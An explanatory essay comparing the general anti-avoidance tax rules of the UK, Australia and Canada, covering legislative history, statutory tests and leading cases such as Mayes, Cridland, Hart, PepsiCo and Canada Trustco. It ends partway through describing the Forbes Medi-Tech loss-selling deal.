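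The Revenue's plan placed more of the burden of proof on the taxpayer. Once the Revenue had shown that a transaction had a tax avoidance purpose, the company would have to show that the transaction was acceptable tax planning. The committee objected that companies would have to prove what Parliament had intended. It also doubted that the Revenue would devote enough staff to clearances, and feared that officials would run such a broad rule through informal guidance. The rule's best-known advocates therefore opposed the Revenue's version. The Chartered Institute of Taxation made similar criticisms. Edward Troup, a City tax lawyer, argued that the government should simplify the tax system instead.

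Clearance mattered because a broad rule makes many ordinary deals slightly risky. A company that could restructure its business in several ways may want to know before signing whether the route with the least tax is safe. Peter Wyman, head of tax at the accountants Coopers & Lybrand, said a country with a general rule needed a system of advance rulings, which the Revenue had already rejected. Years later the CBI, an employers' organisation, complained that companies would seek advice and clearance for every transaction the rule might catch, creating more work for them and for the Revenue.

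The government dropped the plan in the March 1999 Budget, along with a smaller general rule for VAT in the construction industry. It gave very little explanation, but said a general rule remained an option if more targeted legislation proved ineffective. When ministers considered the idea again in 2004, they chose the disclosure regime, DOTAS, instead.

### Aaronson's report

In 2010 a new coalition government reopened the question of a general anti-avoidance rule and asked Graham Aaronson, a barrister who had led the Tax Law Review Committee in the 1990s, to study it. According to Dixon, Aaronson wrote in his report that the decision was finely balanced until the Court of Appeal ruled for the taxpayer in *Mayes*.

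The scheme in *Mayes*, called SHIPS 2, had seven steps. A taxpayer put a small amount of his own money into life insurance policies. A much larger borrowed sum then passed through the scheme without ever reaching him, creating a huge loss to set against his income. The court allowed the loss, which outraged Aaronson and his advisers, who took it as proof that purposive interpretation could not deal with every abusive scheme. Dixon quotes the law firm that won the case, which called SHIPS 2 one of the only avoidance schemes to succeed in court in recent times, and concludes that one rare defeat for the tax authority cannot explain why Britain needed a new rule.

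Aaronson reported in November 2011. He rejected a "broad spectrum" rule because it might stop businesses and individuals from doing sensible tax planning and make Britain less attractive to business. He recommended a narrow rule against abusive arrangements, with safeguards to stop HMRC from gradually extending it. The Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, considered even this populist, since Aaronson had asked whether existing law could stop schemes that many citizens found intolerable. The government accepted the main recommendation, and Parliament passed the provisions without changes. The rule came into force on 17 July 2013 as the general anti-*abuse* rule.

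### The statutory test

Under the *Finance Act 2013*, HMRC must first identify a tax advantage, such as a smaller bill, a bigger repayment or a later payment date. It must then be reasonable to conclude, from all the circumstances, that obtaining it was the main purpose, or one of the main purposes, of the arrangements. HMRC doesn't have to establish what the taxpayer intended. In the Property118 case, the tribunal found that tax was a main purpose but not *the* main purpose, which would be enough to meet this purpose test.

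Much harmless behaviour meets these conditions. A saver who opens an ISA only to pay less tax meets both, but the rule does not apply to her because it also requires the arrangements to be abusive. The act treats arrangements as abusive only if using them "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action", given the tax rules involved.

This is the "double reasonableness" test. The judge has to decide whether anyone could reasonably think the arrangement was reasonable. If a judge considers a company's reorganisation unreasonable but accepts that a sensible, well-informed person could disagree, the company wins, whereas it would lose if the judge only had to decide whether the arrangement was reasonable.

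The act lists circumstances the judge must consider, including whether the results fit the principles and policy behind the tax provisions, whether the arrangements involve contrived or abnormal steps, and whether they are meant to exploit a shortcoming in the law. It also gives examples of possible signs of abuse, such as a claim for repayment of tax that nobody has paid or is likely to pay. But a result like this counts only if it is reasonable to assume that Parliament did not anticipate it. Arrangements may not be abusive if they follow established practice that HMRC had accepted at the time. The British rule therefore begins with the taxpayer's purpose but depends mainly on the purpose of the statute.

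HMRC has the burden of proof, which reverses the Revenue's plan of 1998. It must show that the arrangements are abusive and that its proposed adjustment to the tax bill is just and reasonable. The rule now covers most direct taxes, National Insurance and stamp duty on land, but not VAT.

### The panel and the penalty

HMRC generally cannot apply the rule until it has referred the arrangements, or equivalent ones, to the GAAR Advisory Panel, a group of independent tax specialists. Three of its members consider each case. ICAS's *Dirty dozen*, an update from the Scottish accountancy institute, reports that they normally give an opinion within 60 days of receiving all the material. The opinion doesn't bind HMRC, the taxpayer or the courts, but courts must take it into account. The panel also approves the main parts of HMRC's guidance on the rule, and courts must consider that guidance too.

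Early plans would have put HMRC officials on the panel, according to International Tax Review's *What you need to know about the UK GAAR consultation*. In the final version, no HMRC staff belong to it, and members who disagree give all their opinions, according to HMRC's *Information about the General Anti-Abuse Rule*. HMRC asks them the single test, whether the arrangements were a reasonable course of action. Their answers are then evidence for the double test, whether anyone could reasonably think they were. If one of the three specialists considers an arrangement reasonable, HMRC will find it hard to argue in court that nobody reasonably could.

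At first the rule had no penalty of its own. Aaronson had recommended leaving one out, although he recognised that a penalty would deter more people, and the government promised to keep this under review. Arrangements entered into from 15 September 2016 carry a penalty of up to 60% of the tax that HMRC recovers under the rule.

The penalty can greatly reduce the risk of failure that a taxpayer should accept. Suppose a scheme would save her £40,000 and the promoter charges £5,000. Without a penalty, if the scheme fails she pays the £40,000 she owed anyway and loses only the fee. Ignoring interest, she can expect to gain as long as the chance of failure is below 87.5%. With a 60% penalty, failure costs her another £24,000, so she should refuse if the chance of failure is above about 55%. Most users would struggle to estimate that chance, especially with a promoter telling them the scheme is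 safe.

### The gold bullion opinion

More than two years after the rule came into force, the law firm Burges Salmon asked HMRC about it under freedom of information law. The firm's *GAAR are we there yet* reports that HMRC had not yet used the rule formally against anyone and that no case had reached the panel.

The GAAR Advisory Panel's first published opinion, *GAAR Panel opinion employee reward using gold bullion Company* (2017), concerned a familiar way of paying people, here with gold bullion. The panel sent it to the parties on 18 July 2017, and HMRC published it in August. *First ever GAAR Advisory Panel Opinion* (2017), a summary by the law firm JHA, explains that the case involved a company and two directors who owned all the shares between them.

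The company buys gold on credit, say £100,000 worth, and gives it to the directors. They sell it immediately and use the money to pay the gold dealer on the company's behalf. The company now owes the directors £100,000, which they can withdraw as a loan repayment, much as in the extended version of the Property118 arrangements.

The directors also promise to pay at least £100,000 at some future date to an employee benefit trust, which holds money or assets for a company's staff. The promise presumably lets them argue that they have received nothing of value overall, because they owe as much as they were given. Meanwhile, the company deducts the £100,000 from its taxable profits as a cost of rewarding its staff.

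The tax advantage was a deduction for the company with no income tax or National Insurance on the reward. There was good evidence that gaining this advantage was the main purpose. The directors did not want gold, just as NMB's directors had not wanted platinum sponge. The panel saw "no reason for the steps to involve gold, other than for tax purposes", according to Accountancy Age's *HMRC invokes GAAR to clamp down on gold bullion tax avoidance schemes* (2017).

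The scheme was designed to escape both the ordinary definition of earnings and the special rules on disguised pay, which Parliament had written for payments that go through trusts and other third parties. In considering whether this was abusive, the panel thought the taxpayers were looking for loopholes in "complex interlinking anti-avoidance legislation". The rules written to stop avoidance had themselves become complicated enough for planners to search them for gaps. The panel concluded that neither entering into nor carrying out the arrangements was a reasonable course of action.

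Tax Journal's *GAAR panel's first ruling* (2017) questioned whether HMRC had needed the panel, since the courts would almost certainly have struck down the scheme under ordinary law. HMRC had already said in May 2016 that it did not think the scheme worked. But the article argued that an opinion from the panel could warn people off a scheme long before a final judgment, because almost all the avoidance cases that the courts decided in 2016/17 involved transactions more than ten years old.

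HMRC can also apply a panel opinion to other people who used equivalent arrangements, without referring each of their cases to the panel. Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel* (2022) found 19 published opinions by June 2022. By then, HMRC had reported issuing more than 3,700 notices that applied the panel's opinions to taxpayers, or roughly 200 per opinion. This takes much less work than thousands of separate referrals, but it is possible only because promoters sell the same scheme to many people.

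### How the opinions have gone

For years the panel agreed with HMRC every time. The first exception was HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 26 April 2022*. It was the only one of the nearly two dozen opinions issued by around that time to favour the taxpayer, according to Tax Journal's *Reasonable to avoid s 455 but is it an unreasonable charge*.

Several of the later opinions HMRC has published went against taxpayers. HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 29 July 2026* rejected a scheme to disguise pay. The case concerned "enablers", people who design, sell or otherwise help with avoidance schemes and can themselves be penalised. HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 30 January 2026* rejected an inheritance tax scheme in which people acquired shares in a company and gave them to an employee trust.

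There is no reliable total of the panel's opinions as of late 2026. HMRC publishes an opinion only if it can do so without identifying the taxpayer, so some may be unpublished. The panel can also issue separate documents for the people involved in one scheme, so the total depends on whether these count as one opinion. The gold bullion opinion, for example, had three parts, one for the employer and one for each of the two employees.

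As of October 2026, no tribunal appears to have published a decision on whether a scheme was abusive under the rule. HMRC can often challenge the same schemes under ordinary law, as Tax Journal noted about the gold scheme, and some taxpayers probably give up once they see the panel's opinion. Without a decision, nobody knows how strictly judges will apply the double reasonableness test.

The panel's long run of agreement with HMRC is weak evidence that the rule reaches difficult cases, because HMRC chooses which cases to refer. Tax Adviser found that at least 80% of the opinions published by June 2022 concerned contrived employment schemes, and that their outcomes would not have surprised an experienced practitioner. The panel said in 2021 that many of its cases involved owners taking money out of their companies tax-free.

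### The case the taxpayer won

The 2022 opinion in the taxpayer's favour shows more about the limits of the rule. A company controlled by a few people has to pay a tax charge if it lends money to one of its owners and the loan is still unpaid nine months after the company's financial year ends. Without this charge, an owner could live on loans from the company and never take a taxable salary or dividend.

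In this case the owner, whom the panel called M, borrowed from another company in the same group and used the money to repay the first loan. If M owed the first company £100,000 and repaid it with £100,000 borrowed from the second at a commercial rate of interest, he would still owe £100,000 within the group, but there would no longer be an old loan to tax.

In 2013 Parliament passed a specific rule against owners who repaid a loan and quickly borrowed the money again. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it did not deal with a new loan from a different company in the group. According to Taxation's *Has the GAAR panel reached the limit of its powers*, the panel accepted that the arrangement went against the policy of the legislation and exploited a shortcoming in it, but still found it reasonable.

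The panel favoured the taxpayer because it found none of the steps contrived or abnormal and thought it reasonable for the second company to lend to its main shareholder on commercial terms. Tax Journal's *GAAR panel delivers first opinion in favour of taxpayer* adds that the new loan could lead to a tax charge later, and that the panel did not think value had left the company in a way that escaped income tax.

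Tax Journal's *GAAR advisory panel publishes new opinions* (2017) describes an earlier opinion about a director, Mr A, who owed his company £460,000. The arrangement sent £500,000 through offshore trusts to cancel the debt, and the panel found it unreasonable. Mr A's debt would have disappeared without the usual tax on money taken out of a company, whereas M still had a debt to repay.

Under the 2022 opinion, using a gap in a specific rule isn't abusive in itself. If ministers want to tax loans like M's, they may need another specific rule.

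### Too uncertain or too narrow?

Practitioners complained from the start that they could not tell what counted as abusive. Tax Journal's *Examining HMRC's GAAR guidance* (2013) explains that the guidance accepts that taxpayers can often carry out a transaction in several ways with different tax results, and that the rule does not challenge their choice unless it is abusive. This reassures people whose plans are plainly ordinary, but it helps much less in borderline cases, where the taxpayer wants to know whether the choice is abusive.

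The panel's opinions could have filled in the detail, but most of them concern similar pay schemes. Tax Adviser says, for example, that people trying to leave old film investment schemes cannot learn from opinions about directors' pay whether the rule would apply to them. It adds that the 60% penalty makes this uncertainty more worrying.

One reply is that the people who face the most uncertainty bring it on themselves by engaging in avoidance. Lord Walker dismissed similar fears for this reason in *Tower MCashback*, a case decided without the general rule. Dixon adds that British businesses already live with vague standards in contract, negligence and health and safety law, and he sees no reason why certainty should matter more for a plan to reduce corporation tax. These are reasonable points about contrived schemes, but they don't help a company that has commercial reasons for an unusual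 transaction that would also reduce its tax. The double reasonableness test does help that company, because it resolves genuine disagreement in the taxpayer's favour.

Critics on the other side dislike that protection too. Richard Murphy, a tax campaigner, sat on the interim panel that approved the first guidance. In *Why the Duke of Westminster tax case is dead and buried* (2013), a post on his blog, Tax Research UK, he called the restriction to abusive arrangements a weakness, although he thought the rule would cover all the most artificial schemes. He welcomed the guidance but said in another post, *The argument that tax avoidance is legal is now dead and gone* (2013), that the rule was not the legislation he had wanted.

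Murphy was harsher about the permanent panel, whose members all came from the tax profession. In Tax Research UK's *The new General Anti-Abuse Rule panel is all from the tax profession* (2013), he predicted that HMRC would very rarely proceed if even one member considered an arrangement reasonable, giving each member an effective veto. The published record gives little support to the fear that members would defend avoidance, since Tax Adviser found that by June 2022 the panel had issued a single agreed opinion in every published case. But the veto could still have an effect if HMRC avoids referring cases in which it expects a member to disagree. The concentration on blatant pay schemes is consistent with this, though HMRC may have been prioritising schemes with many users.

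Dixon makes the more fundamental criticism that a general rule should help tax law measure income accurately, while Aaronson was asking when the public would be angry with a taxpayer. A simple transaction can create as large a false loss as a seven-step scheme like SHIPS 2, and deprive the treasury of as much tax, but it is more likely to survive the British test because nothing about it looks contrived. Aaronson would answer that a rule broad enough to catch the simple transaction would also threaten ordinary planning. Dixon advised Jersey, which already had a broader general rule, not to copy the British one, because he thought it would be less effective and more bureaucratic.

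## Australia: a general rule that failed and its replacement

Australia has had a general anti-avoidance provision in its federal income tax law since 1915, almost a century longer than Britain. The version in section 260 of the Income Tax Assessment Act 1936 was far broader than the British rule, but by the late 1970s judges had interpreted it so narrowly that it was close to useless. In 1981 Parliament replaced it with Part IVA of the same act, which the court that had weakened section 260 went on to enforce.

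### Section 260 and the choice principle

Section 260 made an arrangement void against the Commissioner of Taxation, who heads the Australian tax authority, to the extent that its purpose or effect was to avoid income tax, directly or indirectly. The arrangement did not have to be abusive or artificial, and there was no exception for ordinary planning. *Tax Avoidance – A View from the Dark Side* (Bloom, 2016) quotes an even harsher law, an 1895 act of the colony of Victoria that made it an offence to be party to an agreement relieving anyone of income tax, with a penalty of up to £100.

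Taken literally, section 260 would have covered an employee who agreed with her employer to work fewer hours, since the agreement reduced her tax. Nobody thought Parliament meant that, so judges had to limit the section. In *Newton* (1958) the Privy Council, the London court that then heard some final appeals from Australia, held that the section applied only if the visible steps of an arrangement showed that people had carried it out in that particular way to avoid tax. The section did not apply if ordinary business or family dealing could explain the steps.

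Australia's highest court, the High Court, had meanwhile begun to develop another limit, the choice principle. If the act gave taxpayers alternatives with different tax results, they could choose the one with the lower tax. In *Keighery* (1957), for example, a company issued shares to enough people to count as a public company, and so escaped an extra tax on the undistributed profits of private companies. The court saw this as a choice the act left open.

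The principle is sensible in that form, and any workable general rule needs something like it. Twenty years later, the court extended it much further.

### Students who became farmers

Australian farmers could average their income over several years, because a good harvest might follow a run of bad ones. The act extended this treatment to any beneficiary of a trust that ran a farm. In the 1970s thousands of university students bought units in such trusts for a nominal sum.

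To use invented figures, suppose a student earns nothing for four years and $10,000 in the fifth, after graduating. The tax rate is 30% on an income of $10,000 and 10% on an income of $2,000, so she would normally owe $3,000. As a "farmer", she pays the rate for her average income over the five years, which is $2,000, so she owes 10% of her $10,000, or $1,000.

One of these students won in the High Court in *Cridland* (1977). Justice Mason accepted that students did not normally buy into farming trusts and that only the tax advantage explained why these students had. Under the *Newton* test, that should have been enough to defeat the scheme. But the act let beneficiaries of farming trusts average their income, and Cridland had become a beneficiary. The court held that section 260 could not take away a benefit that a specific provision had granted.

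The company in *Keighery* chose between two forms that the act set out for companies, whereas Cridland, who had no farm and no interest in farming, paid to enter a category meant for other people. If that also counts as a choice, nearly every scheme is protected, because a scheme works by satisfying some provision of the act. *Protecting the Revenue* (Pagone, 2017), a lecture by an Australian federal judge, explains that general anti-avoidance rules take effect only when the ordinary provisions have already allowed the tax benefit. Under the reasoning in *Cridland*, a general rule would therefore apply to very few cases.

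*Slutzkin*, decided in the same year, concerned a company whose owners would have owed income tax if it had paid out its accumulated profits as a dividend. Instead, they sold their shares to a specialist dealer for a price that reflected the cash inside the company. Australia had no general tax on capital gains until 1985, so the owners paid no tax on the sale, and dealers had their own ways of extracting the cash cheaply. Chief Justice Barwick held that the owners were entitled to choose a sale over a dividend, and that tax law did not recognise a "doctrine of economic equivalence".

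*Slutzkin* also points to a second defect in section 260. If the court had declared the sale void, the owners would still have held shares in a company full of cash, but there would have been no dividend for the Commissioner to tax. The section could cancel a transaction, but it gave nobody the power to tax the owners as if they had done something else.

### Judges, drafters and the scheme market

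Barwick explained his approach in *Westraders* (1980), in which the court allowed a very large deduction. He thought Parliament had to specify what it taxed as clearly as language allowed, and that judges should not adjust the wording to reach a result Parliament might have wanted. He called the freedom to choose the form of a transaction "basic to the maintenance of a free society". He also endorsed a warning from Justice Deane, who had heard the case in the lower court, that judges who override plain words for the sake of fairness are imposing arbitrary taxation. Justice Murphy dissented, objecting that such literal interpretation made income tax optional for the rich.

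Barwick's argument is strong against judges who invent an anti-avoidance doctrine, and Lord Hoffmann made the same objection to the broad reading of *Ramsay* in Britain. But it is weaker in Australia, because Parliament had already enacted a general rule in very plain words. The drafters deserve some of the blame for the rule's failure, because they wrote a section too wide to apply as it stood and gave judges no guidance on how to limit it.

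A weak general rule also hindered alternatives. In *John* (1989), the Commissioner asked the High Court to adopt the *Ramsay* doctrine. The court refused because Parliament had specifically addressed tax avoidance in section 260 and then in Part IVA, which it thought left no room to imply a further limit.

Once section 260 no longer stopped tax schemes, promoters could sell them widely. Some created losses that existed only on paper. In *Curran* (1974) the High Court let a share trader treat free bonus shares as if he had paid for them. In simplified figures, a trader buys shares for $100, receives bonus shares with a face value of $100, sells everything for $100 and claims a loss of $100. In "bottom of the harbour" schemes, promoters stripped thousands of companies of their assets before tax was due and left the shells with people who would never pay. Parliament made this a crime in 1980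 and passed a retrospective law in 1982 to recover the tax.

Specific rules did not seem to work either. D. G. Hill, a solicitor who later became a federal judge, told a legal convention in 1975 that closing each loophole created another for those astute enough to see it. He was talking about death duties, and he proposed a fairer tax at a lower rate so that fewer people would try to avoid it.

### Part IVA

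Peter Clyne, who wrote guides to tax avoidance, said that the High Court had "virtually killed" section 260 and predicted that it would "assassinate" the replacement, Part IVA, for the same reasons. John Howard, then the Treasurer, told Parliament that Part IVA was meant for blatant, contrived and artificial schemes. Taxpayers who lost a Part IVA case could owe additional tax of 200%.

The Commissioner can cancel a tax benefit if three conditions are met. There must be a scheme, which the act defines broadly enough to include a single agreement or course of action. The taxpayer must have obtained a tax benefit from it, such as a deduction or the absence of some taxable income. And someone who took part must have had the sole or dominant purpose of obtaining that benefit for the taxpayer. The Commissioner cancels the benefit by adding the missing income or refusing the deduction, which repairs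 the defect seen in *Slutzkin*.

Parliament kept a narrow version of the choice principle. A taxpayer can keep a benefit from an election or option that the act expressly provides, unless the taxpayer used a scheme to create the conditions for choosing it.

The High Court of Australia's *Commissioner of Taxation v PepsiCo Inc* (2025) reproduces the eight matters that a court has to consider when it decides the question of purpose. In plain words, they are:

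- how people entered into or carried out the scheme
- its form and its substance
- when it began and how long it lasted
- the tax result it would achieve if Part IVA did not apply
- any change in the taxpayer's financial position
- any change in the financial position of people connected with the taxpayer
- any other consequence for the taxpayer or those people
- the nature of the connection between them.

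The court draws its conclusion from these facts, whatever the taxpayer says he intended. This avoids relying on the person with the most to gain, a problem graders also face when they read a model's account of its own work. Several factors on this list would have counted against the platinum sponge bonuses. The directors received metal in form but cash in substance, they held the metal very briefly, and apart from tax, everyone's finances were the same as if the bonuses had been paid in cash.

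Taxpayers also have to prove that the assessment is wrong, whereas under the later British rule HMRC has the burden of proof. Part IVA has no separate test of whether the arrangement defeats the purpose of the statute, a question Canadian courts have to consider.

### Spotless and Hart

The Commissioner's first major High Court win under Part IVA came in *Spotless* (1996), fifteen years after Parliament passed the new rule. A company with $40 million to invest for a short time deposited the money in the Cook Islands at a lower interest rate than it could have earned in Australia. The Cook Islands charged a small tax on the interest, so Australia exempted the interest from its own tax.

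In invented figures, a $1 million deposit at 15% in Australia would earn $150,000, or $75,000 after 50% tax. At 10% in the Cook Islands, it would earn $100,000, or $95,000 after a 5% tax there. The company argued that it had made a commercial decision to get the best after-tax return. The court called the choice between a commercial decision and tax avoidance a false dichotomy, since a decision can be commercially rational and still have tax avoidance as its dominant purpose. Without the tax benefit, nobody would have deposited the money abroad at a lower rate. Bloom considers *Spotless* a somewhat extreme interpretation in the tax authority's favour.

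In *Hart* (2004), a married couple needed money for a new home and for a property they planned to let. Australia, like Germany in the flat-swapping example, allows a deduction for interest on the let property but not on the home. A lender offered them a single loan in two parts. All their repayments went towards the home part, while unpaid interest built up on the part for the let property.

Suppose a couple borrow $200,000 for their home and $100,000 for a rental property, at 8%. After a few years they owe $250,000 in total. If they had divided their repayments in proportion to the two loans, about $83,000 of the debt would be for the rental property. Under the lender's plan, that share might be $130,000. Their total debt is the same, but they can deduct about $3,700 more interest each year.

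The High Court unanimously refused the deduction for the extra interest. The couple had an ordinary reason to borrow, and their lawyers relied on it, but it did not explain why anyone would direct every repayment to one part of the loan. The decision did not affect the loan itself. Two judges also noted that Part IVA does not apply merely because a business considers tax when it decides to lease its premises instead of buying them.

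The couple's purchase of a home was as genuine as Cridland's degree, but the steps they added were much less strange than a student's investment in a farming trust. The judges who decided *Hart* would therefore very likely have rejected *Cridland*'s scheme under Part IVA. Parliament's new wording and a change in the judges' attitude to tax statutes both contributed to this shift, and their effects can't be cleanly separated.

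### What would have happened otherwise

A tax benefit is the difference between the taxpayer's actual tax bill and the bill they would have had without the scheme. The second bill has to be predicted. Under the original Part IVA, the court considered what "might reasonably be expected" to have happened. The High Court held in *Peabody* (1994) that this required more than a possibility: the prediction had to be sufficiently reliable.

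In *Spotless* the prediction was easy, because a company with $40 million to invest would have earned interest somewhere. The prediction is harder for a corporate reorganisation. Suppose a company wants to move a subsidiary to another part of its group. A direct transfer would cost $10 million in tax, but with a few extra steps the company pays no tax. The Commissioner says the company would otherwise have made the direct transfer, so it has avoided $10 million. The company replies that it didn't need the reorganisation and would never have paid $10 million for it, so without the scheme it would have left the subsidiary where it was and owed no tax.

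This argument becomes more convincing as the tax at stake increases. A company might pay $100,000 in tax to reorganise, but it can credibly say that it would not pay $100 million, so the largest schemes could be the safest. In *RCI* (2011), a case about the James Hardie building materials group, the Full Federal Court accepted this kind of argument. It decided that the company probably would not have made a transfer with such a large tax bill, so there was no tax benefit to cancel. The company did not have to persuade the court that its purpose was innocent.

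Parliament amended Part IVA in 2013. The Commissioner can now compare the scheme with what would remain if the court removed it and left all other facts unchanged. This suits a case like *Hart*, where the couple's actual loan would remain without its unusual repayment terms. The Commissioner can also compare the scheme with a different transaction that would have been a reasonable alternative. When choosing that alternative, the court must pay particular attention to the scheme's substance and its non-tax results, and must ignore the tax that anyone would have owed under the alternative.

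The company in the example can no longer argue that the tax made a direct transfer too expensive, because the court has to disregard the $10 million bill. The company wanted the subsidiary in another part of the group, and a direct transfer achieves that. The government's explanatory memorandum added that it is "not enough to simply assume the non-existence of the scheme".

Australia thus had to amend its general rule to block an argument that taxpayers had learned to use. Three years later, Kujinga (2016), in *The UK general anti abuse rule*, still treated identifying a tax benefit as one of the rule's perennially controversial aspects. Parliament also added a special rule for multinationals in 2015 and another in 2017. The 2017 rule, the diverted profits tax, charges 40% and has a lower threshold than the general rule, because obtaining the tax benefit only needs to be *a* principal purpose.

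### PepsiCo

The diverted profits tax reached the High Court in 2025. PepsiCo and another American company in its group had licensed Schweppes Australia, an independent bottler, to make and sell Pepsi, Mountain Dew and Gatorade. Schweppes bought the flavour concentrate from an Australian PepsiCo subsidiary, which passed nearly all the money on to a group company in Singapore. The contracts gave Schweppes the right to use the brands but did not mention any payment for that right.

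Foreign companies normally owe Australian withholding tax on royalties for their trademarks. The Commissioner argued that part of the price of the concentrate was really a royalty, and that if no withholding tax was due on it, PepsiCo should pay diverted profits tax on the same amount. The avoided withholding tax was only about 1% of what Schweppes had paid, but the diverted profits tax would have been 40% of the royalty, or about $18 million over two years.

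All seven judges agreed that no withholding tax was due, because Schweppes had paid the Australian subsidiary and not the American companies. They split four to three in PepsiCo's favour on the diverted profits tax. The majority thought the price of the concentrate covered only the concentrate, and that Schweppes had promised to promote the brands and build up their value in return for using them. The minority saw one indivisible deal. They reasoned that Schweppes would not have wanted the concentrate without the right to sell it as Pepsi, so its payments had to cover both.

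The two groups then applied the same statutory list to the same evidence.

| Evidence | Three judges for the Commissioner | Four judges for PepsiCo |
|---|---|---|
| The contracts set a price only for concentrate | The form hid a payment for the brands | The form matched the substance |
| PepsiCo had used a similar franchise model since the early 1900s | Slight support for PepsiCo, which had not explained in detail why it used this pricing in 2009 | An established commercial way of doing business |
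| The withholding tax was small compared with the payments | Still large enough to count against PepsiCo | Negligible for companies of this size |
| The arrangement reduced PepsiCo's American tax | Counts against PepsiCo | Counts against PepsiCo |

The majority did not need to comment on purpose to reach their result, because they had already decided that there was no tax benefit. In the lower courts, the trial judge would have imposed the diverted profits tax, but the Full Federal Court rejected it by two to one. Across the three courts, six judges sided with PepsiCo and five with the Commissioner.

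Much of the dispute was about what the parties had agreed. The two appeal judges who ruled for PepsiCo said they would have found a tax avoidance purpose if they had thought the price included a royalty. An objective test removes arguments about the taxpayer's state of mind, but judges still have to characterise the deal and decide how much weight to give each factor. Close splits are more likely in cases that reach the highest court, so this one does not mean that Part IVA is equally unpredictable for a scheme like the one in *Hart*.

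The decision also revealed a difficulty with the 2013 amendment. The Commissioner argued that a company could disprove a tax benefit only by identifying a reasonable alternative in which it would have owed no tax. The majority held that a company can also win by proving that no reasonable alternative exists, because the amended act says that the comparison "must" be with one. PepsiCo had proved this, because a contract that included a royalty would have been a fundamentally different deal. The minority warned that if an alternative to a royalty-free scheme could never include a royalty, the diverted profits tax could never apply. The majority expected cases with no reasonable alternative to be unusual, and relied on facts they called unique, including a fair price negotiated between unrelated companies.

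This reasoning may matter beyond multinationals, because the same amendment governs the main general rule. EY's *ATO releases Decision Impact Statement on High Court PepsiCo decision* (2026) reports that the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) considers the outcome largely confined to PepsiCo's circumstances, but accepts that it raises wider technical issues about Part IVA that the courts may have to clarify. Bloomberg Tax's *Expect Australia Tax Scrutiny Despite PepsiCo Ruling, Pros Say* (2026) reports that the ATO will keep looking for royalties hidden in other payments and assessing diverted profits tax where it thinks the tax applies.

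## Canada: asking whether a transaction defeats the purpose of the law

PepsiCo's case depended largely on what the company and its bottler had agreed, while Canadian cases under the general anti-avoidance rule depend more on what Parliament intended. The taxpayer often admits that a transaction was meant to save tax, and the government often admits that the transaction followed the wording of the act. The judges then have to decide whether the saving defeats the purpose of the provisions that allowed it.

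### From *Stubart* to section 245

In *Stubart* (1984), a profitable company sold its business to a loss-making company in the same group. The seller kept running the business as the buyer's agent, and the buyer set the profits against its old losses. The government wanted the courts to disregard transactions that had no genuine business purpose. The Supreme Court refused to require such a purpose, but it also rejected a purely literal reading of tax law and offered guidelines for limiting avoidance.

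Parliament found the guidelines inadequate and enacted a GAAR, section 245 of the Income Tax Act. *The Supreme Court of Canada and the General Anti-Avoidance Rule*, an article on the first GAAR cases to reach that court, calls the rule a deliberate response to *Stubart* and gives its effective date as 13 September 1988. The judges in *Stubart* had complained of "the action and reaction endlessly produced by complex, specific tax measures".

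Canada adopted its general anti-avoidance rule partly to protect revenue. *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023), the leading recent Supreme Court of Canada judgment, notes that corporate tax revenue in 1985–86 fell $1.2 billion short of the first forecast, largely because companies had found unexpected uses for past losses. A 1987 government white paper criticized specific rules for coming too late and sometimes opening new loopholes. Parliament removed some specific rules that it thought the general rule had made unnecessary.

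### The three questions

The Supreme Court first interpreted section 245 in October 2005, after lower courts had decided more than twenty cases. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Trustco v. Canada* (2005), usually called *Canada Trustco*, set out three questions:

1. Was there a tax benefit, such as a smaller bill, a later one or a bigger refund?
2. Was there an avoidance transaction? Until 2024 this meant one that the taxpayer had not carried out primarily for a genuine non-tax purpose. As in Australia, the court infers purpose from the facts. One such step in a series is enough.
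3. Was the avoidance transaction abusive? The court identifies the "object, spirit and purpose" of the provisions the taxpayer used, then considers whether the result frustrates it.

The taxpayer has to disprove the tax benefit and prove the non-tax purpose. The government has to prove clear abuse, and the taxpayer gets the benefit of any doubt. Most disputes are about the third question, whether the transaction was abusive.

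Canada Trustco, a mortgage company, bought a fleet of trailers and leased them to an intermediary, which leased them straight back to the seller. Bennett Jones' *The Duke Lives Court Finally Rules on GAAR*, a law firm's account of the case, explains that the seller prepaid $116 million of rent, which secured the payments due to Canada Trustco. The company claimed $98 million in depreciation on the trailers. The government objected that the money had moved in a circle and that Canada Trustco had taken no economic risk.

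The company won. Parliament had based depreciation on an asset's cost, a well-understood legal concept, and the judges held that the GAAR did not let them replace "cost" with "amount economically at risk".

On the same day the court ruled for the government in *Mathew*, in which investors had used a partnership to deduct an unconnected company's losses. The act let related parties pass losses to one another in some circumstances, but these investors' relationship was nothing like the ones Parliament had in mind. Under the two rulings, a transaction could be abusive if it used somebody else's losses, but not merely because its money moved in a circle.

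### Selling a company's losses

In November 2007, Forbes Medi-Tech, a drug research and food additive company in British Columbia, had six months of cash left. It also had about $90 million in unused losses and other tax deductions and credits. A Canadian company can carry business losses back three years or forward twenty and set them against its profits in those years, but Forbes had no profits and little prospect of any.

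A profitable company taxed at, say, 25% would save 25 cents for each dollar of losses it could deduct, while Forbes would save nothing. Its finance chief told the board that a deal could bring in 4 to 4.5 cents per dollar of losses, or about $3.5–4 million.

The obstacle was section 111(5) of the act, which stops a company from using its old losses after a person or group acquires control of it, unless the company carries on the same or a similar business. Control here normally means owning enough shares to elect a majority of the board.

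Parliament had already patched this rule several times. The 1958 version applied when more than half of a company's shares went to people who had owned none at the end of the year before. Commentators quickly noticed that a buyer could avoid it by acquiring a single share before the year ended. In 1963 Parliament changed the test from share ownership to control of the company. Another provision later closed a gap for buyers who held an unexercised option on the controlling shares.

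Forbes and Matco, a venture capital firm, designed a deal that these rules would not cover. In 2008 Forbes acquired a new parent company, Newco, and moved its entire business into it. That left Forbes with valuable tax losses but no business. Matco paid about $3 million for a debenture, a loan that it could convert into 35% of Forbes's voting shares and all its non-voting shares. Converting it would give Matco 79% of the equity but not a majority of the votes. Matco also guaranteed Newco at least $800,000 for the remaining shares, but Newco did not have to sell them, so Matco had no option to buy them that would count as control.

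Meanwhile, Forbes needed Matco's agreement to issue shares, pay dividends, sign contracts or pursue any business except the one Matco found for it. A contract with such restrictions could have given Matco legal control if every shareholder had signed it. Matco's managing director therefore bought 100 shares through a company that did not sign. If control still changed hands by accident, Newco would have to buy back the debenture and pay Matco another $1 million.

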